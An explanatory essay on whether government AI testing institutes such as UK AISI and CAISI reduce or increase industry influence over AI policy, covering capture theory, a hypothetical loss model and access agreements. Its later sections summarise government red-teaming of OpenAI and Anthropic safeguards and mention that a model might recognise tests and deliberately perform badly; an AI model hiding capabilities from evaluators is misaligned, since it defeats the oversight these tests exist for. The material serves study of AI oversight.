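# Do public AI research institutions reduce or increase industry influence over AI governance?

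## What public AI research institutions do, and what counts as industry influence

Public AI research institutions are government-funded bodies, accountable to the government, that test, study or build AI models or supply the computing power they need. The UK and the US announced the first institutes for testing advanced models in November 2023, and several other governments followed within a year. These institutions give ministers and regulators a source of knowledge about AI other than the companies that sell it. They also work closely with those companies, which own the models, employ many of the specialists and sometimes supply the hardware. AI policy researchers disagree about whether these institutions reduce or increase the companies' influence over policy.

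The US government can test the safety of cars itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The Associated Press contrasted this with AI in a November 2026 story, which América TeVé ran in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Suppose officials must judge whether a model about to go on sale could help an amateur attack a hospital's computers. The company that built it has the training records, the versions without safeguards and its own test results, but outsiders see these only if the company shares them or a law requires it to.

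In the US, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it also plays a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release. But the leading companies first agreed to share details with it voluntarily, under President Biden. The officials who have to decide whether a model is dangerous therefore rely on the company that would lose the most if they decided it was.

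### Five kinds of institution

People usually associate public AI research institutions with testing institutes, most of which are modelled on the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared it with its American and Japanese counterparts. All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. They mainly do evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, for example whether it gives real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also do research, draft guidelines for industry and coordinate with other governments. They produce test results, testing methods and advice.

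Such an institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it sees models on terms agreed with the developer. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG, concludes that the institutes will guide regulation but not make it. Some companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. This reflects well on the institute, but it also means that the companies decided which institute to work with.

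A technical office inside a regulator has a stronger legal position. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, draws up codes of practice and evaluates general-purpose models for "systemic risk", and it has a unit for AI safety. The Act lets the European Commission, to which the office belongs, demand documents from developers and fine them. Of the institutions CFG compared, only the office had regulatory powers. CFG suspects that combining technical work with regulation may make it harder for the office to win companies' trust. This is plausible, because engineers talk more freely to a visiting scientist than to an inspector.

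The remaining kinds affect industry influence less directly. Public computing programs, such as the UK's AI Research Resource, give researchers time on large machines. The UK program includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and has no legal powers over developers. National laboratories are older and do a wider range of work. Los Alamos, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, does nuclear weapons research and much other science, some of it secret, so it can judge whether a model's answers in those fields are dangerous. It produces research and expert assessments but does not regulate AI companies either.

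Public model builders do more of the work of private developers than other public institutions do. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) and training data are open to inspection. Such a builder gets a working model and first-hand knowledge of what making one involves, but it also has no authority over private developers.

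### When influence becomes capture

Companies have influence whenever officials act differently because of something a company did or told them. Regulatory capture is narrower. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The outcome can be the content of a rule, the way officials enforce it, or the structure of the responsible agencies, such as an agency without the money to do its job.

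An institute might find a serious flaw in a model. If the developer persuades ministers to ignore the finding and the public is worse protected as a result, both conditions for capture are met. If ministers ignore it through carelessness, the developer benefits but has not captured them. If the developer's engineers persuade the institute that its test was faulty, and they are right, their influence has improved the policy.

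Because of cases like the last one, Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and even desirable. Companies have knowledge that regulators need. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior government officials who had fought cybercrime. Congress heard a mixture of real expertise and points that suited the company, and listeners need some knowledge of their own to separate the two.

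In arguments about AI, "capture" often means that established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. This older meaning goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971. The two-part definition includes it, along with cases where companies get rules weakened or prevented. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that rules would be weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors.

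The public interest is the difficult part of the definition. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 distinct goals, including innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and harm prevention. Influence is easier to establish than capture, because two people can agree on every fact about a company's dealings with an institute and still disagree about whether capture took place if they want different things from the policy.

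### What interviews and news reports can establish

Little of this influence happens in public, so Wei and colleagues relied on interviews. They held 17 in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes: one with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the US. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a table of ways companies influence policy, could add to it, and said which mattered most in AI. They mentioned four channels most often.

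| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems officials consider, and how they measure them | Publishing a safety policy of their own, which then frames the debate on regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Argue their case to policymakers directly | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shape what researchers study and whose research gets attention | Funding university laboratories |
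| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |

Withholding information gives companies the most influence over a government that cannot investigate for itself, so a competent testing institute ought to reduce that influence. A shortage of computing power contributes to academic capture. Researchers who cannot afford large computers work with the companies that own them, and one interviewee thought that this tilts research toward whatever is useful to those companies. Public computing gives these researchers an alternative.

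Agenda-setting is more troublesome. One interviewee said that companies prefer to argue "in the . . . technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with an army that knows all the statistics and can produce more of them. Others saw a risk that technical discussion crowds out groups with a political stake in AI but no engineers. Because a testing institute does technical work, it may be better equipped than a parliamentary committee to answer companies' technical arguments, but it can also confirm the impression that AI policy is a matter for engineers.

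Wei and colleagues support building public capacity. They suggest starting with technical expertise in government and civil society, promoted through access requirements, funding independent of industry and public AI infrastructure. They call their discussion of remedies preliminary, and they did not test any of them. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13, but these counts record expert opinion and do not show which changes policy more. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers supplied the list of channels. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. No interviewee suggested that companies were then seeking capture through the structure of governing bodies, though the British and American institutes were only a few months old.

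*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts 27 patterns of industry influence, which it calls mechanisms of capture, into five families: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market pressure, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two team members read each of 100 news articles, and the team recorded 249 instances of these patterns. The most frequent families were influence over knowledge and public debate, and evasion of the law. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

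Of the 100 articles, 75 are Reuters stories from three periods around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The other 25 come from a private forum where researchers shared news about AI regulation. Birhane and colleagues link all 100 articles to the four events in a summary on their laboratory's website, but the paper itself does not. Lobbying appears in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The revolving door, meaning people who move between public office and the companies, appears in 24 percent of the forum articles and 5 percent of the Reuters stories.

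Neither pair of figures measures how often companies do these things. Reporters cover what is new and what they can find out, so the count would not include a private phone call between a developer and a testing institute. The labels also required a lot of judgement. Before they compared notes, the two readers had marked exactly the same patterns in 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common in 35. They discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on.

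An instance in this count also requires less than capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Many instances concern companies that disregard or stretch copyright, privacy, labor or antitrust law, which a company can do without any official changing a policy. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or how the patterns affect regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore needs support from outside the count. The list is more useful as a guide to where to look for capture. Several of its patterns could occur in a public institute as easily as in a ministry, including officials who own a stake in a company, company money for research, and governments that repeat industry's framing as their own.

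### Two rival claims about public capacity

Supporters of public capacity argue that industry gains influence when officials do not understand a technology and must ask someone who does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies that supply this expertise have interests of their own, so their advice can skew policy even if nobody behaves badly. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists regulators' dependence on information from industry among the subtler routes to capture, alongside lobbying and overlapping professional networks. If officials' lack of expertise is the source of industry's influence, a government can partly reduce that influence by having its own testers, computing and models. Companies can still make their case, but officials can check their claims instead of relying on their word.

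The opposing claim is that public capacity gives industry a new way to influence governance. An institute that will need a company's models in the future has a reason not to embarrass that company. Araujo and colleagues record the criticism that the first institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Pressure can also come from higher in government. The US administration recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and some critics fear that the center's findings will be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry.

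*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, could have great power over such a regulator and could capture it without corruption. Teachers, lawyers, doctors and other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens would also have reasons to pressure it. The argument applies only partly to a testing institute, which is less worth capturing because it cannot forbid anything. But a developer can still gain credibility with customers and legislators by telling them that a government institute has tested its model.

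The same institute may learn a great deal that no company would have volunteered and still soften its language to keep its access. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to an AP story in América TeVé. Supporters of public capacity can take this as a sign that even the companies see the need for a competent examiner. Skeptics will answer that companies seldom ask for a stronger examiner if they have reason to fear it, and that CAISI cannot block a release. Because the request fits both readings, a better test would be whether CAISI publishes a finding that OpenAI does not want published.

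## When a regulator's own expertise weakens industry influence: the theory

After the 2007 financial crisis, Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, built a formal argument that officials' lack of expertise gives industry its influence. He wrote in a blog post, *new working paper* (2011), that the more complex a field is, the more its policy will tend to favor the regulated industry. The argument applies even to regulators who take no bribes, don't hope for a job in industry, and want only what is good for the public.

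### Why an honest regulator defers to the firm

Suppose an official has to decide what safeguards a new AI model needs before release. She wants the model to give amateurs no real help in making a pathogen but still answer biology students' ordinary questions. She does not know which filter settings would achieve this. The developer has a much better idea, because its engineers trained the model and tried many settings.

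The official can block the release, leave everything to the developer, guess which filter settings to require, or ask the developer. A guess might let dangerous answers through or block harmless textbook material. The developer's advice will probably be closer to the right settings, although the developer wants looser filters than she does because refusals annoy customers. So she asks, and accepts advice biased toward looser filters because it is still better than her own guess.

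The developer can work this out too. It can slant its advice up to the point where the regulator would do better by guessing or by blocking the release, and the worse her guess would be, the more it can slant the advice. If she had her own testers, the developer could slant its advice less. She would not need to run every test, because the developer could not know which of its claims she would check.

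### McCarty's two models

McCarty's *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) begins with the arguments over financial reform. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks and limit the products they could sell. Opponents replied that this would impede innovation and restrict credit. A middle group wanted to leave the structure of finance alone and give the agencies more capacity and powers to look for systemic risk, fraud and predatory lending. The Dodd-Frank Act largely followed the middle group's approach. Proposals for AI cover a similar range, from bans on some models to no regulation at all, and public testing institutes belong in the middle.

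In this first model, the regulator needs specialized information that the industry has. Legislators can ban an activity, leave it unregulated, or create an agency to regulate it. Moss and Carpenter explain in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that an agency pursuing the public interest may still make policy that looks favorable to industry, because it has to rely on what businesses tell it. That policy may be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation, so legislators can be right to delegate to an agency that they expect to lean towards industry. The fact that firms did well is therefore not enough to show capture.

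Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture from strong capture. A regulation with benefits B and costs K is worth having if B − K reaches some threshold η. Capture is strong if the loss C from industry influence pushes the total below that threshold, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if it does not. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a threshold of 0, a loss of 3 is weak capture and a loss of 7 is strong capture. Weak capture is a reason to repair the regulation, while strong capture can be a reason to abolish it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but they base this on research about older American agencies, such as those for mining, radio and drugs.

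McCarty's second model, in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), adds the firm's own efforts to control its risks. The firm has most of the knowledge about what different policies would do. The parties then act in roughly this order:

1. The legislature decides whether to give an agency the power to regulate the firm.
2. The firm decides how much to invest in regulating itself.
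3. The agency monitors those efforts and learns from them. It has no other way to learn.
4. The agency regulates, using whatever it has learned.

McCarty's main result is that outcomes move closer to what the firm wants as policy becomes more complex. He also finds that the firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will expropriate the investment. For example, an AI developer might study how criminals misuse its model and discover a cheap way to detect them. An agency with similar aims would probably turn the discovery into a rule that the developer could accept, but a stricter agency might use it to justify monitoring every customer. A developer that expects this has a reason not to do the study, which would leave the agency without the findings.

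The legislature cannot cure industry bias simply by appointing tougher regulators, because a tougher agency may learn less than a friendlier one. But the friendlier agency may use what it learns partly for the firm's benefit.

Both problems come from the agency's dependence on the firm for knowledge. McCarty's 2017 model is explicitly about fields where officials find it very hard to establish their own sources of expertise. A public institute with its own testers and computers is an attempt to establish one. The model therefore explains why a government might want such an institute, but it cannot show that the institute would work, because it assumes that none exists. In a passage that Moss and Carpenter quote, McCarty recommends that agencies in complex fields make the careers and training of key staff more independent of the industry.

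The history of other agencies provides some support for this. Moss and Carpenter report that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had built their own scientific expertise and were more independent of the industries they regulated. Cuéllar thinks the expertise gave them legitimacy and autonomy. But the comparison covers only four agencies, and an agency that is already independent may also find it easier to recruit scientists.

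If industry influences regulators because they know too little, some standard remedies for capture could make the problem worse. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that a government should divide oversight among several regulators, because a firm then has to collude with all of them. This makes sense if regulators know a great deal and are tempted to trade favorable decisions for personal gain. Moss and Carpenter point out that it does not help regulators who lack knowledge, and may leave each one more dependent on industry insiders. One office with forty engineers can probably check a developer's claims better than four offices with ten engineers each.

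### When a biased institute is still worth having

A public institute can know a lot and still be biased. A hypothetical example helps show when the bias matters more than the knowledge. The example and its numbers are made up, and don't come from McCarty or any other source cited here.

A regulator chooses how permissive the release terms for a new model should be. Her choice is x, and the best choice for the public is w. Across many models w averages 0, with negative values for dangerous models and positive values for harmless ones. Its variance, s², measures how much the best terms differ between models. The public's loss is (x − w)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The developer knows w but wants w + b, which is more permissive than is best for the public.

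Without an institute, the regulator can let the developer choose x, which gives the public a loss of b². Or she can act without information and set x = 0 for every model, which gives an average loss of s². She picks the option with the smaller loss, written min(b², s²). She cannot ask the developer for advice and then subtract b, because the developer would expect this and exaggerate.

Now the government creates an institute. With probability q, the institute finds out w. But its staff have drifted towards industry by an amount c, so they recommend w + c and believe that they are recommending what is best. The regulator does not notice the drift and follows the recommendation, which costs c². If the institute fails to find out w, she is back where she started. The expected loss is therefore:

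q·c² + (1 − q)·min(b², s²)

The institute does harm only if c² is greater than min(b², s²), that is, if its advice is worse than what the regulator would have done without it. The table uses s² = 4 and q = 0.6.

| Developer's bias (b) | Institute's drift (c) | Loss without institute | Loss with institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
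| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.35 |

When b is 1.5, the regulator would follow the developer if there were no institute. Following an institute that has moved most of the way to the developer's position is still better than that. The institute would do harm only if it favored industry more than the developer does, which is hard to imagine.

When b is 3, the developer's aims are so far from the public's that the regulator would rather decide without information than rely on the developer. She ignores the developer when it asks for very permissive terms, but she accepts nearly the same terms from an institute with a drift of 2.5, because it is a public body that she trusts. This raises the loss from 4 to 5.35. A biased institute is therefore most dangerous when officials would otherwise have been rightly suspicious of the company.

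Greater competence makes the outcome worse in that case. If the institute learns w nine times in ten instead of six times in ten, the loss rises further, to about 6.03, because the regulator follows the biased advice more often. More staff and better equipment help only if the drift is small enough.

Complexity has the opposite effect. Suppose that models differ much more, so that s² is 16. Acting without advice now gives a loss of 16, so the regulator follows even the developer with b = 3, at a loss of 9. This is a simple version of McCarty's result that a regulator accepts more bias when the problem is harder. The institute with a drift of 2.5 now reduces the loss from 9 to 7.35. An institute that is harmful in a field officials partly understand can therefore be useful in one they barely understand.

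This drift can happen in good faith. Moss and Carpenter describe James Kwak's "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb the industry's worldview and come to believe that advancing its agenda serves the public. They also discuss work by the economist Luigi Zingales on whether special interests can capture academic economists, whose advice regulators treat as neutral. An AI institute could drift in both ways, because its staff talk to developers every week and the outside researchers who might correct them may depend on the same developers for computing power.

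The example treats q and c as separate, but an institute may have to accept some drift (c) to get the access that raises q. Suppose that an independent institute has no drift but gets little access, and so finds out w only 30 percent of the time. With b = 1.5 and s² = 4, the loss is about 1.58. An institute that softens its advice to keep the developer friendly might have c = 1 and q = 0.6, for a loss of 1.5, which is slightly better for the public. If its drift were 1.2, the loss would be about 1.76, and the independent institute would be better. An institute could therefore be right to defend its closeness to companies by pointing to the access it gets, but it would need to know how far its judgement has drifted, and its own staff are badly placed to assess this.

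The example also leaves out what the government would have done without the institute. If the government would otherwise have passed a disclosure law that cut the loss to 1, the institute with c = 1 and a loss of 1.5 would be the worse choice, even though it improves on the 2.25 from doing nothing. The example makes two other simplifications that matter for AI. It treats terms that are too strict and terms that are too loose as equally harmful, although a model that helps someone start an epidemic does far more damage than one that is released late. It also assumes that the developer knows the same amount whatever the regulator does.

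### Would companies produce less information?

*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) drops that last assumption. In its model, an industry can take costly actions that pull a regulator's preferences towards its own. Some of these actions are pure rent-seeking and give the public nothing, as a dinner for officials usually would. Others also produce information that reduces uncertainty about the policy, as a careful study of a product's risks usually would. Companies pay for such a study partly because it may change the regulator's mind. If nothing they do can change it, they have less reason to pay, and the public loses the information.

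In *Harnessing Industry Influence*, Tai concludes that legislators should generally want a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than they are and whom the industry can sway through activities that produce information. Tai prefers this to a regulator who shares the legislators' views and is immune to influence. If the regulator starts two steps too strict and the industry's studies move her back two steps, she ends up where the public wants her and knows more than she did. Tai calls this "harnessing" and contrasts it with insulation, the usual strategy of restricting industry's influence.

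Tai's evidence comes from three sets of cases: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission under Gary Gensler, a pair of rulemakings at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a 1984 American law on hazardous waste. The waste law had "hammer" provisions, default rules that would take effect if the regulator missed its deadline. In each set, a starting position further from the industry's wishes was accompanied by more information from the industry and a final policy it liked less. These cases show that harnessing can happen, but not how often. A regulator who starts strict may also end strict for other reasons, such as public anger at the industry.

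Tai and McCarty seem to disagree about hostile regulators, but their models differ in what firms expect their information to do. In McCarty's 2017 model, a firm facing an agency with different aims invests less because it fears the agency will use its work against it, and the agency learns less. In Tai's model, a regulator that starts out hostile can lead the industry to produce more information, because the industry expects this to make the regulator less hostile. An AI developer could easily be in both positions at once. It would pay for a study showing that its safeguards hold if the study might end a delay to its release, but it would be much less eager to look for a danger that nobody else suspects.

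This makes Tai's objection stronger against some institutes than others. It is strongest where information is expensive to produce, the company has no other use for it, and the regulator will do something the company dislikes if it doesn't get the information. American drug regulation works roughly like this, since a company has to show evidence before it can sell a new drug. Moss and Carpenter cite it as a field where the informational benefits of regulation overcome the problem in McCarty's model.

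The objection is weaker where companies would produce the information anyway. A developer has to measure what its model can do in order to improve and sell it, and it will not stop because a public institute does so too. The objection is also weaker where a company can release a model without anyone's approval, because the company then has little to gain by persuading the regulator, unless it fears a stricter law later.

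A public institute also differs from the kinds of insulation that Tai criticizes, which restrict companies' attempts to influence regulators or make those attempts less effective. The institute can leave companies free to make their case while giving officials another source to compare it with. A developer might produce better studies if it knows that someone competent will read them, but it would have less reason to submit anything if officials always deferred to the institute.

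### Expertise that neither side has yet

McCarty and Tai mostly treat information as something that a company has or can get. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg (2018), in *Beyond regulatory capture*, argue that the usual talk of capture has limited our understanding of expertise. In their account, companies in industries such as oil, aviation and nuclear power tend to ignore the risks they create, which are spread over many people and may be far in the future. Regulating such risks takes expert knowledge that often exists only inside the industry, which is why scholars worry about capture. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg propose instead that regulators and companies can produce expertise together, using the protection of critical infrastructure as their example.

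If companies have tended to ignore a risk, they may not know how to control it, so they may have no answer to withhold from an institute. For example, nobody has a fully reliable way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is testing it. The developer knows how it trained the model, an institute may know more about how spies or criminals would use it, and either might fail to solve the problem alone. The developer always knew w in the made-up example, but here neither side knows it. They may be able to find out only by working together, which requires some closeness between them.

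The argument is much less persuasive when the developer already has the answer. For example, a developer's records show how many customers its staff have banned for trying to build malware. To learn that number, an institute needs the records rather than a joint research project. A developer that offers collaboration in place of facts it could hand over keeps control of what the institute finds out.

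Joint work can also create a bias that is harder to see than a withheld document. An institute and a developer that design a test together will probably choose one that the developer can run cheaply and that suits how it builds models. Even if the test is sound, officials may neglect dangers that it cannot measure. An institute can reduce this risk by working with several developers and with researchers who have no stake in any of them.

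### Three tests for a public institution

These arguments suggest three questions about any public AI research institution. Can it get information without firms' consent? Does it publish findings that firms would dislike? Do its findings change what firms must do?

Consent matters because a developer that can refuse a test can also choose which tests to allow. It may allow tests of a model it knows to be harmless and postpone tests of one that worries it. The institute would then report accurately on everything it saw and still give officials too favorable a picture. A legal right to demand documents reduces this dependence on consent, and so does a model that anyone can download and test. A government that builds its own models also learns something about costs and methods, which helps it check companies' claims. Few institutions will be completely independent of developers' consent, because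 unreleased models are on the developers' own computers. It is therefore more useful to ask which facts an institute could still establish if a developer stopped cooperating.

Publication matters because the harm in the example came from a drift that the regulator did not notice. Findings that developers dislike are among the few signs of independence that outsiders can observe. An institute that has never embarrassed a developer may have examined only good models, but it may also have learned to avoid embarrassing anyone. A single critical report does not prove independence either, since an institute could be hard on a small company and gentle with the one whose models it most needs access to. When some details would be dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, the institute can still publish its conclusion and give the details to people with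 the authority to check them.

The third question is about power. In the example, the regulator set the release terms. If she has no authority to do so, the developer chooses w + b whatever the institute finds, and the loss is b². With b = 3 the loss is 9, even if the institute is always right and has no drift. The institute's findings may still have an effect if customers avoid a model it criticized, or if the developer fixes a flaw to protect its own reputation, but the developer then decides how much to respond.

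Legal force would also give the developer a reason to produce evidence in its own defense, as in Tai's model. The developer would have much more reason to court the people who write the institute's reports, too, because a critical report it could previously ignore could then delay a release.

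## Access to models: what governments receive and what companies control

In May 2025, UK AISI began trying to break the safeguards that OpenAI had built to stop its models from helping people misuse biology. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI later described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), in enough detail for readers to follow a government test from start to finish.

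### One test from start to finish

The test took place under an agreement that OpenAI calls voluntary, and OpenAI has a similar one with CAISI. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for abuse, none of which customers ever get. It also supplied "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have some of their guardrails removed. Testers need these versions to learn what a model could do without its safeguards, because refusals only show how strong the safeguards are.

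OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would probably have banned UK AISI's staff because they looked like attackers from the outside. The company's consent therefore matters even when anyone can buy access to the model.

The testers looked for ways around the safeguards, OpenAI made changes, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The reports led OpenAI to change its software, change how it enforced its rules, and retrain its filters. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, the testers could still defeat them, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings and would probably have gotten an ordinary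 user banned.

OpenAI does not say how many weaknesses remained when it released either product, or what would have happened if UK AISI had thought a release was unsafe. The institute could have objected, but it had no power to delay a release.

The company published the detailed public account on September 12, after both products were on the market. Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the same day. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given the institute in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that are not public. UK AISI and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, both sent readers to the companies' websites for the findings. The companies therefore chose which of their own flaws to describe, though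 there are good reasons not to publish a guide to breaking a company's safeguards.

Anthropic's account suggests that such findings can still have a large effect. The company gave both institutes versions of its models with no safeguards, some safeguards and all safeguards, along with a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. After the testers found one serious weakness, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness, although no law required it to do so.

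CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent led to an even faster response. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Cooperation was easy here because OpenAI and the public had nearly the same interest in keeping strangers from taking over customers' accounts. A harder case would be a weakness that OpenAI could fix only by blocking many harmless questions, which would annoy customers and lose it sales. Neither company describes such a disagreement. There may have been none, or the companies may have left them out because their blog posts were about successful partnerships.

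### What the agreements promise

The British and American governments have published different amounts about their arrangements with developers.

| Agreement | Date | What is public | Access promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024 | Press release | Major new models, before and after release |
| UK with Anthropic | February 2025 | Full memorandum | None stated, but joint research with UK AISI continues |
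| UK with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Full memorandum | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Press release | Models before release, plus later assessment and research |

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the 2024 agreements and the American institute's plan to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* covers the 2026 agreements. By then, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Both companies and the government can therefore change the terms, and a new administration can also give the testers different priorities.

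The two press releases omit terms that a contract would settle: how long before a model's release the company must supply it, which versions CAISI can insist on, what happens if the company supplies a model late, and whether CAISI may publish a finding without the company's agreement.

The British memoranda are public but short. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), agreed by DSIT, the science and technology department that includes UK AISI, lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It does not define "priority" access, which could mean access before other governments, before customers or only before the general public. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is even vaguer. Both memoranda allow separate binding agreements, and Anthropic refers to "respective agreements" with UK AISI and CAISI, so there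 may be more detailed terms that are not public.

Neither memorandum mentions publication or any right for the company to review findings first. Such a right could be harmless if it only gave the company, say, a week to point out a factual mistake or a detail that would help criminals. But it could also let the company demand softer wording or delay a report until after a launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies have such a right with UK AISI or CAISI, or what it would allow them to do.

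The memoranda cover commercial projects as well as testing. Google DeepMind's includes a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to British departments and a version of its Gemini model built around England's national curriculum. It states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic describes this as building on its memorandum. These projects give the department running the tests other reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, though none of this shows that a commercial project has affected a test.

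The terms of a related arrangement have been hard to obtain. An administration official stated that a voluntary framework for disclosure and review before release was complete by August 1, 2026. Six days later, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the full text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). In a declaration to a court, Protect Democracy (2026) stated that neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department's export control bureau had acknowledged the request by early September. The request did not ask for CAISI's agreements as such, but if the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether a company has done what it promised.

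### What governments have learned, and what they have not

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased advanced models. According to NIST, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and specialists from other agencies can join the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government scientists can use secret knowledge about weapons that they could not enter on a company's public website.

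That expertise is also part of why companies cooperate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run tests on national security, because only they have the necessary sensitive knowledge. Anthropic makes a similar point about the institutes' skills. So an institute has something to bargain with despite having no legal powers, at least while its staff know things the developer cannot easily learn elsewhere.

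UK AISI's best-known test was of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. According to its summary, Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. One of the institute's simulations has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

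Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Canada, France and Japan already had their own institutes, but Anthropic decided which foreign government could access Mythos Preview, and none of the three had access.

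The test is also weak evidence that UK AISI is independent of Anthropic, because the institute largely confirmed the company's earlier public claim that Mythos Preview was dangerously capable. A finding that the model was not unusually capable would have been more awkward for Anthropic.

The New York Times reports that UK AISI researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. The companies' own accounts of what they supplied are consistent with this. OpenAI and Anthropic list safeguard designs, internal policies and models without safeguards, but neither mentions training data or training methods.

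A government that can test a model but cannot see the company's training records can learn far more about what the model does than about why it does it. Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, but it is harder to show that one is safe. A model that does badly on questions about pathogens may know little biology, or it may have learned to do badly on questions that look like a test. The training records might help to settle which is true. UK AISI studies whether models recognize tests and change their behavior, but it has to look for signs of this from the outside.

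Even if every developer stopped cooperating, a government could still test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. AISI found in 2026 that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute shut out by the leading companies could therefore estimate what their models could do about half a year earlier. That would help with long-term planning but not with deciding whether an upcoming release is safe. The comparison covers only cyber tasks, and the institute could not use it to assess a particular company's safeguards.

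### Has access made UK AISI deferential?

In both its August and September 2026 findings, UK AISI named leading developers in connection with alarming behavior. These findings can help check whether its need for access makes it lenient toward companies.

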